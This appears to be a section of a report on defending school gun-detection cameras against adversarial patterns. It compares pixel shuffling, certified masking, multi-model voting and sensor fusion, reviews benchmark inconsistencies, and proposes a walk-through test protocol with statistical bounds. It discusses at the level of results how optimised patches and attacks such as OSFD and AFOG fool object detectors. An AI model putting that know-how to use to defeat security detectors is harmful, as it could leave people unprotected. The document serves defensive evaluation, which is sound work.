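RAND's team tested a more drastic alteration on their small CIFAR-10 classifier. They shuffled the pixels of each picture in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective, whatever else the attacker knew about the model. It also reduced accuracy by 20%, because such networks recognise local shapes, which shuffling breaks up. It is unclear from the report whether accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, from 73% to 53%, or by a fifth, to about 58%.

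The protection depends on keeping the shuffle secret. If the shuffle is the same for every picture and an attacker learns it, the attacker can apply it during optimisation and compute the exact gradient for the original pixels. A vendor would therefore give up much of its detector's accuracy for a defence that could fail if the shuffle leaked.

RAND's other trial examined a defence for cases where a model is stolen. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and uses only one. If somebody steals that model, the defender replaces it with another, so the thief has full knowledge of a model no longer in use. But each model learns from less data. Under the same black-box attack, a single model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, while three models trained on a third each kept only 10% to 12%, little better than guessing among ten labels. Zhang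 and colleagues concluded that splitting the data makes sense only when theft is likely.

### Guarantees for patches of limited size

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for the objects it covers, no patch of a given size can defeat the defence. The proof holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

Running the detector on many copies of a picture, each with a different part masked, can provide such a guarantee. Suppose a picture is 400 pixels wide and a patch can be up to 40 pixels wide. If nine vertical masks are each 80 pixels wide and placed 40 pixels further along than the last, at least one will hide the whole patch, wherever it is. If the detector would find the object in every masked copy of the clean picture, it must also find the object in the copy of the attacked picture where the patch is hidden, whatever is printed on the patch.

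DetectorGuard adds a second model, hardened against patches, that scans the picture for signs of an object and raises an alarm if it finds them where the main detector has reported nothing. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it was the first provable defence against patches that hide objects from detectors, and it reduced performance on clean pictures by less than 1% in tests on three standard collections. That small loss is encouraging, but it doesn't measure what share of objects the guarantee covers.

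Masking protects small objects poorly, because a mask big enough to cover the permitted patch may also cover the whole object. A handgun 23 pixels long would fit inside one of the 80-pixel masks above. The mask that removes the patch could then also remove the gun, and the proof would fail. *PBCAT* criticises certified methods more broadly, saying that they work only against very small changes and take a long time to run. In the example, the detector has to examine nine extra copies of every frame.

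The guarantee also covers only hiding attacks. If the system reports anything found in any copy, a pattern that resembles a gun can cause a false alarm by fooling the detector in just one of them. The defence can therefore leave the school as exposed to false alarms as before, or more so.

### Combining scales, cameras and sensors

RAND's researchers favoured making the attacker fool several systems at once. They proposed analysing each picture at several sizes, with a separate model for each size, because their own patches worked only within a narrow range of sizes. They also recommended combining different sensors, since a printed pattern that fools a camera shouldn't fool radar. They tested neither measure under attack.

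The benefit of using several models depends on how the system combines their outputs. Suppose three models make independent errors, and each misses 10% of visible guns and wrongly reports a gun in 1 of every 10,000 harmless encounters.

| Rule for raising an alert | Guns missed, no attack | False alerts, no attack | Guns missed if an attack blinds two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one model reports a gun | 0.1% | 3 in 10,000 | 10% |
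| At least two models report a gun | 2.8% | 3 in 100 million | 100% |

Raising an alarm when any one model reports a gun makes hiding a gun harder, but lets an attacker cause a false alarm by fooling one model. Requiring two models to agree has the opposite effect. No voting rule makes both attacks harder, so a district has to decide which error it fears more. The table's assumption that models err independently is also optimistic, because models trained on similar pictures tend to fail on the same ones.

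An adaptive attacker can optimise against all the models at once. Liu's vehicle texture, for example, succeeded in 76.8% of simulated tests against the four dissimilar detectors it was designed to fool. Different types of sensor are a bigger obstacle, but Nguyen and colleagues describe physical attacks on infrared and lidar systems as well as ordinary cameras.

Poorly combined sensors can fail without an attacker. In 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. RAND's researchers conclude that a simple majority vote would not have been enough, and that a system should keep track of each object even when its label changes. A gun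 detector also needs to do this when its label for an object switches between "phone" and "gun" from frame to frame.

### What human verification can and can't stop

Human verification protects mainly against false alarms, because reviewers never see the guns that the software misses. Nobody appears to have measured how well it works against adversarial objects.

Reviewers could help catch guns that the software misses if it showed them more than its confident detections. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending a picture to a person when models working at different scales disagree. This would add to the work of reviewers, who already see mostly harmless pictures. Zhang and colleagues also want people to monitor the system for unusual patterns of failure. They estimate that a fix would take days to weeks to develop and hours to install as a software update, and that retraining staff would take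 weeks.

### Why published results are hard to compare

A buyer can't rank these defences by their published scores. Winter and colleagues found that researchers use different pictures, detectors and definitions of success. One study counts an attack as successful if the wrongly labelled box's overlap with the object, measured as intersection over union, is more than 0.3, while another sets the threshold at 0.5.

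The symbol *ε* also means different things in different attacks. It caps the total change in EBAD, but only the change at each step in the CAA attack. With *ε* set to 5, OSFD changed pixel values by up to 7. A small maximum change isn't necessarily hard to see. OSFD had the lowest maximum of all the attacks tested, but its pictures looked more altered than those from the mildest version of EBAD, both to the researchers and on a measure designed to match human perception.

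Small technical differences can also decide whether an attack works. TOG, an older attack, reduced the mean average precision of one implementation of the YOLOv3 detector from 78.7% to 1.9%, but that of another implementation only from 75.8% to 59.5%. AFOG, a recent attack, left the DETR detector with a score of 13.2%, but the score rose to 66.6% when the researchers resized the altered pictures to their original dimensions. A defence that happened to resize pictures would have seemed very effective against AFOG.

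Winter's team tested four attacks on the same seven detectors and pictures. OSFD was the strongest and transferred best, reducing the scores of most detectors by more than 70%, including several it had not been optimised against. DINO, a recent transformer-based detector, was far more resistant, and the other three attacks lowered its score by less than 5%.

The paper's conclusion that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors is broader than its results support. DETR is also based on transformers, and OSFD cut its score by about 90%. DINO's score fell by 40% when the researchers built the OSFD attack on a model with the same type of image-processing network. DINO's resistance may therefore depend partly on how much it differs from the models attackers use.

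The benchmark covers only digital changes to whole pictures. The team excluded patches because they are visible by design and have to be measured differently. It excluded physical attacks because printing, lighting and camera angle are hard to standardise. Those conditions matter most for a school camera, so a school needs its own test.

### Walk-throughs and controls

A sound test is measured in complete walk-throughs, in which a person enters the camera's view, follows a set route and leaves. Testers record whether the system raised an alert and how long it took. The Escondido test could not yield a detection rate because it had no count of walk-throughs.

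Counting each frame as a separate test would greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence, because 500 nearly identical frames provide little more evidence than one. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded 500 frames for every combination of four patches and 20 arrangements of distance, position and light. In 53 of the 80 combinations, YOLOv2 found the vase either in all 500 frames or in none.

Their scoring method also shows why a test needs controls. For a patch *P* tested under a set of conditions *E*, with *n* frames in each, the score is

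$$S(P,E) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{f_{\varnothing,e} - f_{P,e}}{n}$$

where *f*_{∅,e} is the number of detections without a patch in condition *e*, and *f*_{P,e} is the number with it. At the closest distance under an LED bulb, YOLOv2 missed the vase in every frame even without a patch. With one of the optimised patches placed slightly to the right, it found the vase in only 2 of 500 frames. A simple count of misses would have rated that patch almost perfect there, whereas this score comes out just below zero. For a gun detector, the same subtraction works with walk-throughs in place of frames.

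A test of both kinds of attack needs six types of object, carried along the same routes.

| Object carried | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Replica gun, unaltered | Ordinary misses |
| Replica gun with a random pattern | Misses caused by any change in appearance |
| Replica gun with an optimised pattern | Misses under attack |
| Phones, umbrellas, tools and musical instruments | Ordinary false alerts |
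| Harmless object with a random pattern | False alerts caused by any change in appearance |
| Harmless object with an optimised pattern | False alerts under attack |

The testers should state what the designer of the optimised patterns knew about the detector. Patterns made with a copy of the software test the worst case, while those made without access to the product show how likely an outsider is to succeed. If the product has a defence, the designer must include it when optimising the worst-case patterns. The testers can publish success rates and test conditions without releasing the patterns.

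They should also fix the software version and confidence threshold in advance, and vary the distance and lighting. Three routes at different distances, each walked in daylight and in dim light, give six conditions. Ten walk-throughs per condition add up to 60 for each type of object and 360 for the whole test. At two minutes each, the walk-throughs would take 12 hours, which a district could spread over several days when the building is empty.

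### How much 60 walk-throughs can prove

Suppose the system detects the unaltered replica in all 60 walk-throughs. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the miss rate is *p* and the walk-throughs are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

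A system that catches the gun in all 60 walk-throughs could therefore still miss about one gun in 20. A single miss would raise the limit to about 7.7%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the testers would need 299 walk-throughs without a miss. The ten walk-throughs in any one condition are much weaker evidence, since a system that misses a quarter of guns in dim light would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

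Comparisons between objects are also imprecise at this sample size. If the system missed 3 of 60 unaltered replicas and 12 of 60 with an optimised pattern, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 to 27. That would be reasonable evidence that the pattern increases misses, but a poor estimate of the increase.

The independence of the walk-throughs matters as much as their number. Suppose six people each walk past ten times, and the system's success depends entirely on a person's height, clothing and way of holding the replica. The 60 walks then give only six independent results, and the upper limit rises from 4.9% to 39%. Adding people, replicas and cameras is more useful than repeating walks with the same officer. The same applies to patterns, as the tests on cars showed.

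The rate of ordinary false alerts has to be extremely low, and staged walk-throughs can't measure it realistically. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless encounters without an alert. The hypothetical district with 100,000 encounters a day would have that many in one morning, so it is better to run the software on normal school days with alerts going only to the testers. A few weeks of this would also cover changes in weather, clothing and after-school activities.

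The last part of the test covers the people who review alerts. Reviewers who know a test is under way will expect guns and look harder, so the testers should mix unmarked staged alerts in with ordinary ones. The vendor, the district and the police need to agree beforehand on a point where every staged alert stops, well before anyone sends officers. The testers should record how many guns the reviewers reject, how many harmless objects they confirm, how long they take, and whether a cancellation reaches everybody who received the alert. By the same arithmetic as before, reviewers who correctly confirm 60 staged guns in a row might still reject one in 20.
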